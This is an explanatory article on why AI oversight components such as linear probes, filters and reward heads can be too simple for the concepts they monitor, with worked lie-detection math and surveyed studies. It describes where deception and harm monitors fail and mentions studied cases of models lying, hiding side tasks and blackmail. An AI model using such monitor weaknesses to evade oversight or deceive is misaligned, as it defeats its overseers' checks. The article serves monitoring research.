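# When an AI Oversight Component Is Too Simple for the Concept It Guards

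## What an oversight component is and when it is too simple

Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, use smaller automated parts to watch or train them. These parts are called oversight components, and they score, block or reward what a model does. Some look for misuse while the model answers a user. Others grade the model's answers during training, and the grades affect what it learns.

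Most oversight components are far simpler than the model they oversee, and often this does no harm. But a component can compute only certain functions of its input, and sometimes none of them comes close to the concept it should detect or reward. This is a capacity mismatch, and more training examples cannot fix it because the component has no good function to learn. Its symptoms are much like those of two more ordinary problems, too little training data and a change in the inputs after training. Each problem needs a different repair, and a team that mistakes a capacity mismatch for either of the others can spend months collecting data that won't help.

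### Probes, filters and reward heads

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each token, every layer of the network computes a long vector of numbers, its activations. A linear probe is a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations and compares it with a threshold. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, an Anthropic study of defences against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards), use a probe of this form:

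probability of harm = σ(w · x + c)

Here x is the vector of activations, w holds one weight for each number in x, c is an offset, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts only w and c. The probe scores each token separately, so judging a whole prompt requires a rule for combining the scores. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tests a plain average as its simplest baseline. If the combined score passes the threshold, the system can intervene.

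A safety filter is a separate classifier that reads the text of the user's prompt, the model's response, or both. Like a probe, it outputs a score, and a score past a set threshold triggers a flag or a block. Many filters are themselves language models with billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), so they are small only compared with the model they guard. Probes and filters both count as monitors because both are used for detection.

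A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Developers then use the scores to train another model, the policy. The reward head is the last layer of the reward model. It is usually linear, and it turns the model's internal vector h into a single number, w · h + c, which is the same arithmetic as a linear probe without the threshold. Developers can train the layers beneath a reward head along with it, so that h comes to suit the head, whereas a probe uses activations from a model built for another purpose. However those layers are trained, the reward head still outputs only one number per response.

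Monitors are simple mostly to keep costs down. Kramár and colleagues point out that checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost. A probe avoids this because it reads activations the monitored model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that a probe reading 46 layers, with 4,096 numbers each, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with roughly 8 billion for one pass through a separate model with 4 billion parameters. The ratio is about 21,000 to one, and it is much larger for smaller probes. By the formulas in *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026), a probe that reads one layer at the last token needs 2H operations for the entire text, where H is the width of the layer, while a text monitor with P parameters needs 2PL for a text of L tokens. The advantage shrinks if the developer cannot access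 the model's own activations and has to run the conversation through another model to produce them.

The component that reads all the traffic is under the most pressure to be simple. Cunningham and colleagues built a two-stage filter in which the first classifier was about a third the size of the second and passed on to it only about a tenth of what it read. The small classifier still used some 77% of the compute because it read everything. Operational constraints explain less of the simplicity of reward heads. The usual training methods push a policy toward higher scores, so they need the head to output a single score.

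### Recall and AUROC

Recall is the share of actual positive cases that a monitor flags. It depends on the monitor's threshold, so a recall figure is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026) reports both. Its probe has about 350,000 parameters and carries a running memory from token to token, so it is much more complex than a linear probe. With its threshold set to flag at most 5% of harmless agent sessions in a validation set, the probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test set. A monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text caught 72.7% under the same limit. With one extra graphics processor for the probe, running it alongside the monitored model cut that model's output speed by 0.6%.

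AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC needs no threshold, but a monitor with a high AUROC can still fail at the threshold used in practice. Suppose 1% of harmless conversations score higher than every harmful one, and the rest score lower. The AUROC is 0.99. But Cunningham and colleagues set their thresholds so that a classifier refuses only 0.1% of ordinary chats, and at that setting this monitor would catch no harmful conversations.

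### Three sources of error

A component's hypothesis class is the set of all functions it could compute under any setting of its parameters, and its capacity is the richness of that class. A linear probe's class contains every weighted sum of the activations, with every possible offset. A filter's class contains every function that a network of its size and shape could compute, which is a far larger set but still a limited one.

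A bigger class may not improve detection much. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) compares three probes on detecting harmful prompts by their F1 score, which combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. A linear probe with 5,377 parameters scored 86.86. A small neural network with 1,382,147 parameters, about 257 times as many, scored 88.20. The larger class could not correct most of the linear probe's errors on that task.

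Statistics has a standard way to separate what the class costs from what the data cost. Write R(f) for the average error of a function f, and compare three functions: the one that training produced, the best one in the hypothesis class, and the ideal one, meaning the best that any function of the same input could do. As *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) sets it out,

R(trained) − R(ideal) = [R(trained) − R(best in class)] + [R(best in class) − R(ideal)]

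The first bracket is the estimation error, which comes from having too few examples to find the best function in the class. More data reduces it. The second bracket is the approximation error, which more data cannot reduce. A capacity mismatch is a large approximation error on the inputs that matter. Enlarging the class generally lowers the approximation error and raises the estimation error. Some texts call approximation error "bias" and estimation error "variance", though *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) cautions that the two pairs are similar but not identical.

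Even the ideal function can make mistakes. If the input lacks the relevant facts, no component reading that input will do well, however large it is. A richer hypothesis class cannot fix this, because the problem is access to information.

The identity also assumes that the component receives the same kind of input in use as in training. Real deployments break this assumption all the time, which adds a term for the change in error due to distribution shift, equal to the trained function's average error on the new inputs minus its average error on the old. For example, Kramár and colleagues found that their probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, and that training on long prompts directly raised the training cost more than tenfold for similar results.

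An average over all tokens can work well on a short prompt but dilute a brief harmful passage in a long one until its effect vanishes. Kramár and colleagues changed the combining rule so that the highest-scoring tokens determine the result, and accuracy on long prompts improved without any long prompts in the training data. The terms are therefore less separate than they look in the algebra, since changing the hypothesis class can help with what looks like pure distribution shift. But they found that broad generalization also required more varied training data.

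### A worked example: belief, assertion and lie

Lie detection gives an example of a capacity mismatch that is small enough to check by hand. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) offers one workable definition of a lie, which is a later response that contradicts the model's "default belief". The default belief is the answer that the model's ordinary assistant persona gives consistently when it has no incentive to lie. To test consistency, the paper samples five answers to the same question.

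Let b be the model's belief about a statement, +1 for true and −1 for false, and let a be its assertion, +1 for affirming the statement and −1 for denying it. The model lies when a and b differ. Suppose the four combinations are equally likely and a probe can read both a and b perfectly.

| Belief b | Assertion a | Lie? | Product b × a |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | no | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | yes | −1 |
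| −1 | +1 | yes | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | no | +1 |

A linear threshold flags a case when w₁b + w₂a + c is above zero. Flagging both lies requires w₁ − w₂ + c > 0 and −w₁ + w₂ + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0. Leaving both honest cases alone requires w₁ + w₂ + c ≤ 0 and −w₁ − w₂ + c ≤ 0, which add up to 2c ≤ 0. No value of c satisfies both conditions. The four cases form the "exclusive or" (XOR) pattern, and the course chapter *The XOR Problem* traces the classic proof of its difficulty to Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert in 1969.

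A threshold on a weighted sum of b and a can classify three of the four cases correctly. The rule "flag when b − a is greater than 1" catches the denial of a believed statement but misses the affirmation of a disbelieved one, so its recall is 50% with no false alarms. Another rule flags everything except the case where both are +1, so its recall is 100%, but it also flags half of the honest cases. Although both rules are 75% accurate, the AUROC of any weighted sum of b and a is exactly 0.5 here, the same as chance. This is because flipping the signs of both b and a swaps the two lies with each other and the two honest cases with each other, while reversing the order of the scores. So for every pair in which a lie scores higher than an honest case, there is another pair in which the lie scores lower.

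Logistic regression, the standard way to train a probe, does not find the 75% rule. It adjusts the weights to make the predicted probabilities fit the labels, and it penalises confident mistakes heavily. Raising the weight on either a or b increases the predicted probability of lying for one lie and decreases it for the other, and the penalty on the second outweighs the gain on the first. The best setting is therefore zero for every parameter, so the probe outputs a probability of 0.5 for every case.

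Lee and Kondor (2026) measured this in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*. They mapped two ±1 variables into a 64-dimensional space with a random linear map and a shift, then trained probes on 5,000 examples to tell whether the variables were equal (the same task with the labels swapped). Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on the two classes, was 0.501 for linear probes and 1.000 for probes that could also use products of pairs of coordinates. The extra dimensions did not help the linear probes because every coordinate was still a weighted sum of the original two variables plus a constant.

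Adding the product b × a as an input solves the problem. The product is −1 for every lie and +1 for every honest case, so a negative weight on it separates them, and the weights on b and a can stay at zero.

Grammatical agreement is similar, since a subject and verb agree if both are singular or both plural. Lee and Kondor fed the scores of 30 simple probes at each of the two words into a final classifier. On the largest model they used for this test, a linear classifier had an AUROC of 0.755, limited by approximation error. It was above chance presumably because real sentences do not fall into four equal groups. A classifier with all pairwise products reached 0.872, and one restricted to a single product of two weighted sums plus a linear part reached 0.955. The classifier with all the products could compute every function the restricted one could, but training did not find one that performed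 as well, so its shortfall was mostly estimation error. Its score of at least 0.995 on its own training data points to overfitting.

The failure in the lie example can also look like distribution shift. If the model believes every statement in the training set, b is always +1, a lie is just a denial, and a linear probe that looks only at a is always right. In use, the probe misclassifies every statement that the model disbelieves. The training data were too narrow, but adding the missing cases does not fix the linear probe. When it is retrained on all four cases in equal number, its output becomes a constant 0.5. The same data would have fixed a probe that had access to the product of a and b.

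### Usable information

In the example, b and a together settle whether the model lies. Information theory in its classic form, due to Claude Shannon, would therefore credit the probe's input with all the information about lying that there is, and it has no term for the fact that a linear probe can extract none of it. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, supply one. Let V be a hypothesis class whose functions put out probabilities, X the input and Y the label. Define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average penalty that any function in V can reach when it predicts Y from X, where the penalty is −log₂ of the probability that the function gave to the correct label. Define H_V(Y) in the same way for functions that see no input. The usable information is the difference:

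I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information measures how much a given hypothesis class V can reduce uncertainty about a label by using the input. V must include functions that ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

For the lie detector, half of the cases are lies, so the best blind guess is 0.5, with a penalty of −log₂(0.5) = 1 bit per case. The best logistic function of b and a is also a constant 0.5, with the same penalty, so the usable information for the linear class is 1 − 1 = 0 bits. When the input includes the product of b and a, making the product's weight more negative pushes the probability of the correct label toward 1 and the penalty toward 0. The usable information then approaches 1 − 0 = 1 bit, the maximum possible.

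The logistic probe gets zero bits even though the earlier rule got three cases out of four right, because "linear" covers more than one hypothesis class. Any claim about usable information applies to only one exact class. A component that draws a hard line and reports the observed frequency of lies on each side can extract about 0.31 bits from the same input. A logistic probe cannot, because its probability has to rise or fall smoothly with the weighted sum.

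Xu and colleagues conclude that computation can create usable information, which would be impossible under Shannon's definition. In their example, an encrypted message and its plain text carry the same Shannon information about the sender's plans, since unlimited computation could turn one into the other. But a reader with ordinary abilities learns almost nothing from the encrypted message and a great deal from the plain text. Multiplying b by a creates usable information in the same way, on a much smaller scale.

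A component is too simple only relative to a concept and the representation that encodes it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (Almudévar and Ortega, 2026) makes a related point about comparing networks: two representations that look different to a restricted observer can look identical to a more expressive one. The lie example shows how arbitrary the difficulty can be. Suppose that a model's activations hold b and the product b × a, but not a itself. No information is lost, because multiplying the two gives a. A linear probe can now detect lies perfectly with one weight, but it can no longer read the assertion a, which is now the product of two stored quantities, just as the lie was before.

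This is why a tiny probe can compete with a filter millions of times its size. The filter starts from text and has to compute every useful feature itself, whereas the probe gets features that a much larger model has already computed. Experiments have to establish which concepts large models store in a form that a weighted sum can read. They seem to do so at least for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham and colleagues found that their linear probe let through fewer jailbreaks than the smaller of their two external classifiers and almost matched the larger. The probe did best when it could read all of the model's layers, with about 1.4% of attacks succeeding, and did worse when it could read fewer. It also flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

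## What a too-simple component learns instead

When a component's hypothesis class doesn't contain the concept, training still returns a function, and that function often scores fairly well on the training data.

For components that output probabilities, statistical theory identifies which function it is. For a function f, the average of the penalty used earlier to define usable information splits in two:

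average penalty of f = H(Y | X) + average of D(p(x) ‖ f(x))

Here p(x) is the true probability of the label given the input x. H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that would remain even if f matched p exactly. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when f(x) equals p(x) and positive otherwise. Changing f affects only the second term, so with enough data training settles on the function in the class with the smallest average divergence from p. The Stanford lecture notes *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) give a short derivation and describe the result as a projection of the truth onto the model. Halbert White's "Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Misspecified Models" (Econometrica, 1982) gives the precise conditions.

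The average in the second term is over the training inputs, so errors on a rare kind of input raise it only slightly. The component can lower the average by using any cue that correlates with the label on common inputs, even one that has little to do with the concept.

### A lie detector that ignores belief

In the worked example, all four combinations of belief b and assertion a were equally common, and logistic regression learned to output 0.5 for every input. Suppose instead that the model believes 90% of the training statements, and affirms half of those it believes and half of those it disbelieves.

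The best logistic function now outputs 0.9 whenever a is −1 and 0.1 whenever a is +1, regardless of b. Its parameters are w₁ = 0, c = 0 and w₂ = −ln 9, or about −2.2, because σ(ln 9) = 0.9. To check this, let y be 1 for a lie and 0 for an honest case, and let p be the output. At the minimum of the penalty, the errors y − p must average to zero, and so must the products b(y − p) and a(y − p).

| Belief b | Assertion a | Share of cases | y | p | Share × (y − p) |
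|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.045 |
| +1 | −1 | 0.45 | 1 | 0.9 | +0.045 |
| −1 | +1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.1 | +0.045 |
| −1 | −1 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.9 | −0.045 |

The last column adds up to zero. Multiplying each entry by b gives −0.045 + 0.045 − 0.045 + 0.045 = 0, and multiplying by a gives −0.045 − 0.045 + 0.045 + 0.045 = 0. The penalty is a convex function of the parameters, so a point that satisfies all three conditions is the overall minimum.

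Belief drops out because a positive weight on b would help with the denials and do equal damage with the affirmations. (If affirmations and denials were not equally common, some weight on b could survive.)

With a threshold of 0.5, this probe flags every denial and nothing else. Its output is correct exactly when the model believes the statement, so its accuracy on any dataset equals the share of statements in it that the model believes.

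| Share of statements believed | Accuracy | AUROC | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% (as in training) | 90% | 0.90 | 0.47 bits |
| 50% | 50% | 0.50 | 1.74 bits |
| 10% | 10% | 0.10 | 3.00 bits |

A constant output of 0.5 would give a loss of 1 bit in every row. So on balanced data this probe does worse than one that receives no input, and its outputs don't show this, since they are still 0.9 and 0.1. When the proportions are reversed, only one in ten of the denials it scores at 0.9 is a lie.

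A tenth of the training examples already contradict the rule "denials are lies", so the training set isn't missing anything here. Adding a million more examples in the same proportions would only make the estimate of ln 9 more precise.

Changing the proportions changes the fit but doesn't fix the probe. If the model believes a share q of the statements, the best weight on a is ln((1 − q)/q). The weight is zero at 50% and has switched sign at 10%, so the probe flags every affirmation instead. Buja, Berk and colleagues (2014), in *Models as Approximations, Part I*, prove more generally that in least-squares regression, the best linear fit depends on the mix of inputs if and only if the true relation is nonlinear. Their result applies directly here because least squares gives the same outputs as the probe in this example, 0.5 − 0.4a. They also point out that a wrong model can look nearly right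 over a narrow range of inputs, as happens when the training set consists almost entirely of statements the model believes.

A component with an adequate class is much better off. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) covers cases in which the inputs change but the rule linking them to labels stays the same, and the class contains that rule. For a large set of such problems, ordinary training on the old data alone does as well as any method can, up to a constant factor.

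### When the data cannot separate cue from concept

A probe of any size will rely on a cue if the cue and the concept coincide throughout its training data. A probe's reliance on a cue therefore doesn't show that its class is too small.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) studies the language model Gemma-2-9B in a simple game. The system prompt states a secret bit, and the reward favours telling the truth to an ally and the opposite to a rival. After reinforcement learning, the model lied to the rival every time. Jayabahu then trained a linear probe to read the true bit, using only conversations with allies, in which the true bit and the answer the game calls for are always identical. On conversations with rivals, the probe's AUROC was 0.006, which means its predictions were almost perfectly backwards. A linear probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

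The linear class was adequate all along, even though an AUROC of 0.006 looks like an extreme version of the bottom row in the table above. The better probe had about twice as many training examples, so separating the labels may not account for all of the gain. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be reading a stored copy of the prompt, which is much easier than reading a belief. The result still rules out limited capacity as the explanation for the low AUROC.

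In this game, the truth is the exclusive-or of the required answer and the listener's role. A linear probe fails on this pattern in the lie example, so the concept's logical form would suggest that it fails here too, but the activations also contained the truth value itself.

A component can also learn the cue from less extreme data. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) considers a setup in which a linear function of the concept's own features classifies every example correctly, so the cue can't improve accuracy. The trained probe still used the cue because it was trained to separate the classes by the widest possible margin, and a correlated feature can widen that margin.

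So a probe's reliance on a cue is weak evidence about its capacity. Changing the data gives stronger evidence. For instance, one can refit the same probe on examples where the cue is present without the concept, or the reverse. *Models as Approximations II* (2016) proposes reweighting the existing data to see whether the coefficients change.

### Probes for malicious prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) examined probes meant to recognise malicious prompts. They trained a support vector machine, a standard classifier, on a language model's last-layer activations at the last token, using one malicious and one benign dataset. Accuracy on held-out prompts from the same two datasets exceeded 98% in every combination.

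Other datasets gave very different results. Across seven models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families, the probes classified only 0% to 43% of the prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench as malicious, though both datasets contain only malicious requests. They correctly classified 79% to 95% of the prompts in Dolly, an unfamiliar benign dataset. Their mistakes were therefore mostly unfamiliar malicious prompts classified as benign.

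Wang and colleagues tested what the probes had learned by having GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocuous while keeping the grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models classified only 8–37% of these cleaned prompts as benign. GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to remove phrasing typical of malicious datasets, and accuracy on them rose from 21–37% to 83–100%. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must account for most of the difference.

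The probes were also sensitive to vocabulary, raising false alarms on 40% to 80% of safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. The original tests could not have exposed any of this because surface features were enough to do well on them. A naive Bayes classifier that only counted words and short word sequences scored between 84% and 100% on those tests.

The models did much better when asked directly. Three of them were told to judge whether prompts were safe, and they were right on 96.5% to 100% of the items in two benign and two malicious datasets. This is good evidence that the models can compute something close to harmfulness. It doesn't show that a weighted sum could detect it at the last token, because answering the question involves further computation. The test also covered only the original prompts, so it doesn't show whether the models would have judged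 the cleaned ones correctly.

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is "inherent to the probing paradigm". They base this mainly on a comparison of classifiers on Gemma-3-4B. Logistic regression and a neural network with 100 hidden neurons also reached 99% on familiar data and fell to between 23% and 30% on cleaned prompts.

This comparison shows only that extra capacity didn't fix the failure on this training data. The training sets contained few or no examples of malicious phrasing with harmless content, so they did no more to steer a larger model class toward the concept than a smaller one. The study therefore demonstrates a data problem but leaves open whether a linear probe has enough capacity to learn the concept from better data. The most helpful next experiment would be to add some cleaned prompts, labelled benign, to the training set and refit the linear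 probe.

Results from other probes suggest that a linear class can often do better than this. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, trained probes to detect harmful replies. Three of the four test sets pair the same user prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that detects only the topic scores an AUROC of 0.5 on them. One of these paired sets is easier because its harmless replies are stock refusals, but the other two pair opposing recommendations about the same dilemma. A linear probe that pools its scores across tokens averaged an AUROC of at least 0.984 when trained on examples from the test distribution. The same kind of probe averaged between 0.87 and 0.89 when trained on 590 synthetic conversations from a generator given only the definition of the concept. Because the probe class is the same in both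 cases, the gap comes from the training data.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) also suggests that probes don't always follow surface patterns. Its probes on Llama 3.1 8B identify which capabilities a user's query calls for. On 220 queries with deliberately misleading wording, they classified the targeted property correctly 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for classifiers that used word sequences or sentence embeddings.

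### Deception probes that fail on new lies

Lie detection is a more direct check, because researchers have tried a larger class of probes as well as different data. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, trained several kinds of probe on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B and tested them on four datasets of lies unlike those in training. Logistic probes averaged an AUROC of 0.47. Quadratic probes, which add the kind of product terms that solved the exclusive-or problem, averaged 0.42.

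The scores were worst on a dataset in which the model denies knowing how to carry out a hazardous task. At the two layers tested, logistic probes scored 0.14 and 0.13 and quadratic probes scored 0.16 and 0.12, so both usually ranked the lies below the honest answers. Both had probably learned a cue whose relation to lying is reversed in this dataset, much as the toy probe does when most beliefs are −1. Logistic probes fitted separately to each test dataset averaged 0.93, but the comparison is not like-for-like because they read the model's activations on a follow-up question, whereas the other two kinds read those on the original response.

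*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) makes the comparison within a single class, linear probes. Probes trained on role-played deception in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had AUROCs of 0.61 to 0.87 on three other deception datasets. Probes trained on those target datasets reached 0.87 to 0.95.

They then searched for a small set of directions in the activations, between 8 and 15, and restricted the probe to those. With its weights still fitted only on the role-play data, the restricted probe improved from 0.71 to 0.93 on one difficult dataset and from 0.61 to 0.83 on the other. The search used labels from the target datasets, so it doesn't show how to build a monitor without target data. But it does show that some linear probe transfers to these datasets, and that ordinary training on the role-play data failed to find it. The evidence covers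 one model and one source of training data.

Greater capacity can help. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) found in *Telling FIBS* that more training data and more probe capacity both improved the detection of agents pursuing hidden side tasks, although their largest probe also read more of the activations than their simplest ones.

### Probes for the next action

In *Internal-State Probes Read the Situation, Not the Action*, Fomin, David and LeVi tested whether probes can warn of a harmful action before the model takes it. In one experiment, they gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the beginning of an unsafe response and read the activations at the last token supplied. A probe on those activations identified the prompt's domain almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.999. The best probe for predicting what the model did next reached 0.801, and its accuracy was only 5.1 percentage points higher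 than always guessing the more common outcome.

If the model behaves badly more often in some domains than in others, a probe can beat chance at predicting the next action just by recognising the domain. Such a probe should do poorly on a domain it hasn't seen. The results roughly fit this, since training on one domain and testing on another gave zero or negative transfer in five of six pairings.

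This fits a probe that has learned the situation as a cue, but it doesn't explain why the probe learned it. The probe's class may be too small to pick out signs of the coming action. The training data may not have separated action from domain well enough. Or the activations may not yet determine which action will follow, since a language model usually picks each token partly at random, so the same internal state can lead to either outcome.

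Fomin and colleagues also compared two versions of a blackmail scenario on Gemma-3-27B-IT. The versions share their opening text, and the model's internal states were indistinguishable until the first point of difference. They had to match because the model processes text from left to right, so identical text produces identical activations. No probe can tell the two versions apart before that point, whatever its size or training data.

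On Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a direction that separates a fine-tuned version of the model from its base version with an AUROC of 1.000 crossed its alarm threshold in none of 342 cases in which the model went on with an unsafe response. Limited capacity doesn't explain this failure either, because the direction perfectly captured the contrast it was built from, which was between two versions of a model.

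The Llama probes' AUROC, small gain in accuracy and failed transfer are compatible with all three explanations. Training linear and richer probes on the same activations, with both outcomes well represented in every domain, would narrow them down. Guard models' failures on multi-step tasks are similarly hard to explain, with the added difficulty that these models have only the text to work from.

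## Linear probes and concepts that are not a single direction

As the lie example showed, whether a linear probe can detect a concept depends on what the model's activations contain. Developers don't choose what the model stores, so they have to find out by experiment, and one conjecture has guided much of that work.

### The linear representation hypothesis

The linear representation hypothesis holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property of the input, such as its language or sentiment. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trace the term's popularity to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, and count 447 new papers that used it in 2025. On the usual reading, an activation vector is a sum:

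x = f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + f₃v₃ + …

Each v is the fixed direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is present. A probe with weights w then computes

w · x = f₁(w · v₁) + f₂(w · v₂) + f₃(w · v₃) + …

If w is at right angles to every direction except v₁, the other terms vanish and the probe measures only f₁. This would make a monitor easier to build, since training would only have to find one direction.

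In practice a model can store more features than its activations have dimensions. Their directions can't all be at right angles, so a reading of one feature also picks up others. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) therefore distinguishes linear representation (the sum above) from linear accessibility, where a weighted sum of the activations can recover each feature. It proves that the number of accessible features can still grow exponentially with the number of neurons, although nonlinear decoding has an advantage.

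A bigger worry for oversight than interference may be that the hypothesis is about the features a network uses, and the concept a developer cares about may not be one of them. For example, a network could have a perfect direction for belief and another for assertion but none for lying.

Lee and colleagues also distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. A single counterexample refutes the strong version, while the weak version is very hard to refute but does not establish whether any particular concept is a direction. They argue that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature definition and dataset. For example, the GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test by adding and subtracting vectors ("king" to "queen" as "man" to "woman"), but under 30% in a larger test.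 *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise concludes that the hypothesis is a family of claims.

Lee and colleagues point out that the main mathematical arguments for linearity cover only a model's last layer, while many probes read middle layers. A result for one model also may not hold for its successor, or for the same model after more training, especially if the probe supplies the training signal.

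### The Othello network

In the board game Othello, two players place black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips lines of the opponent's discs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model on lists of moves from 20 million random games. The training data didn't include the board itself, but the model's top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. They also trained probes to predict from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty.

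Linear probes got at least 20.4% of squares wrong at every layer. On an untrained network they got about 27% to 29% wrong, so training the network helped them only a little. A two-layer probe, which is a small neural network, got 1.7% wrong at the best layer. Its error was not similarly low on the untrained network, so it wasn't simply working out the board from the list of moves.

The linear probes had probably learned to detect whether a square was occupied, but very little about its colour. About 53% of the squares were empty. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be wrong on half of the remaining 47%, an error rate of 23.5%. The linear probes did only slightly better than that.

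This looked like a clear capacity mismatch and evidence against the linear representation hypothesis. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then probed the same network but labelled each disc "mine" or "yours" from the point of view of the player about to move, instead of "black" or "white". Linear probes for the new labels were right on 90.9% of squares at the first layer tested and 99.6% at the best layer. In the same comparison, linear probes for "black" and "white" never exceeded 75.0%. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found almost the same accuracies for "mine" and "yours", from 90.8% to 99.5%.

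The reason is the exclusive-or pattern again. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m × t = +1 and white when m × t = −1. Even if a probe can read both m and t, it can't get the colour from a weighted sum of them. Nanda speculates in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the two-layer probe had learned to do this multiplication itself.

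The network also seems to use the directions that the linear probes found. Nanda and colleagues added a vector to the activations to change a disc's owner, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without the edit and 0.10 with it, about the same as the 0.12 from Li and colleagues' more complicated method.

Both sets of probe results are correct, since linear probes are too simple to capture "black" but can capture "mine". The remedy is very easy here because anyone watching the game knows whose turn it is. Nanda found that a linear probe trained only on positions with the same player to move reads black and white almost perfectly, and works fairly well on the other player's turns if its output is reversed.

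Finding labels that suited the model took some insight. Nanda found them after noticing neurons whose behaviour alternated from one move to the next. A developer who wants to detect deception has no such clue, but the two-layer probe worked without one. When a two-layer probe beats a linear one, the model may still store everything linearly, in terms that differ from the labels.

### Circles and number lines

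Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describe features that relabelling can't reduce to one direction. They searched the activations of GPT-2 and Mistral 7B for multidimensional features that can't be split into parts that are independent or never occur together. In both models, the days of the week lay in order around a circle, and so did the months. Experiments that altered the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B indicated that the models use them for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day two days after Monday.

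Engels and colleagues note that a circle is linear in one sense, since it lies in a flat plane. A linear threshold cuts that plane along a straight line, so a probe can separate any run of consecutive days, such as the weekend, from the rest. It can't detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday", because no straight line has those three days on one side and the other four on the other. A few extra dimensions in which the days differ could remove this limit.

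The value of a number is closer to a single direction. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, gave three models addition problems with numbers of two to ten digits and trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values at every layer, and two-layer probes were not clearly better. Adding a vector along the probe's direction made Mistral 7B give a larger answer in up to 73% of cases.

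But the probes came within 1% of the true number less than half the time. The correlation can still be near-perfect because the logarithms (base 2) range from about 3 to 33, and a 1% error is a difference of only 0.014 on that scale. A probe with such a high correlation can therefore be unreliable near a precise cutoff. Two-layer probes did no better, so a larger class of probes may not help much. The models may store the numbers imprecisely, or the training set of roughly 7,000 examples may have been too small.

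Lee and colleagues list other exceptions, including numbers that lie along a spiral during two-digit addition. This needn't conflict with the results of Zhu and colleagues, because if the spiral climbs steadily, a linear probe can read the number from the height alone. Lee and colleagues also cite work that found directions for relations whose terms often appear together in text, such as country and capital, but not for rarer ones, such as company and chief executive.

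*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls the strong hypothesis "almost certainly false" for language models like these, but finds abundant evidence that single directions approximate some features well. That seems right, so a developer has to test each concept separately.

### Why a small training set hides the problem

Testing on the training data isn't enough, because a linear probe with thousands of inputs can fit almost any small dataset. A theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965 makes this exact. Take p points in N dimensions, and assume that they are in general position, meaning that any N or fewer of them are linearly independent. There are 2^p ways to sort them into two classes. The number that a flat boundary through the origin can separate is

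C(p, N) = 2 × [(p−1 choose 0) + (p−1 choose 1) + … + (p−1 choose N−1)]

Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, proves the formula by adding one point at a time. If a separable sorting of the first p points has a boundary that passes through the new point, a tiny shift can put that point in either class, so the sorting yields two new ones. Otherwise it yields one. Forcing the boundary through the new point removes one dimension, so the number of sortings that yield two is C(p, N−1). Hence C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N−1), and applying this repeatedly gives the formula.

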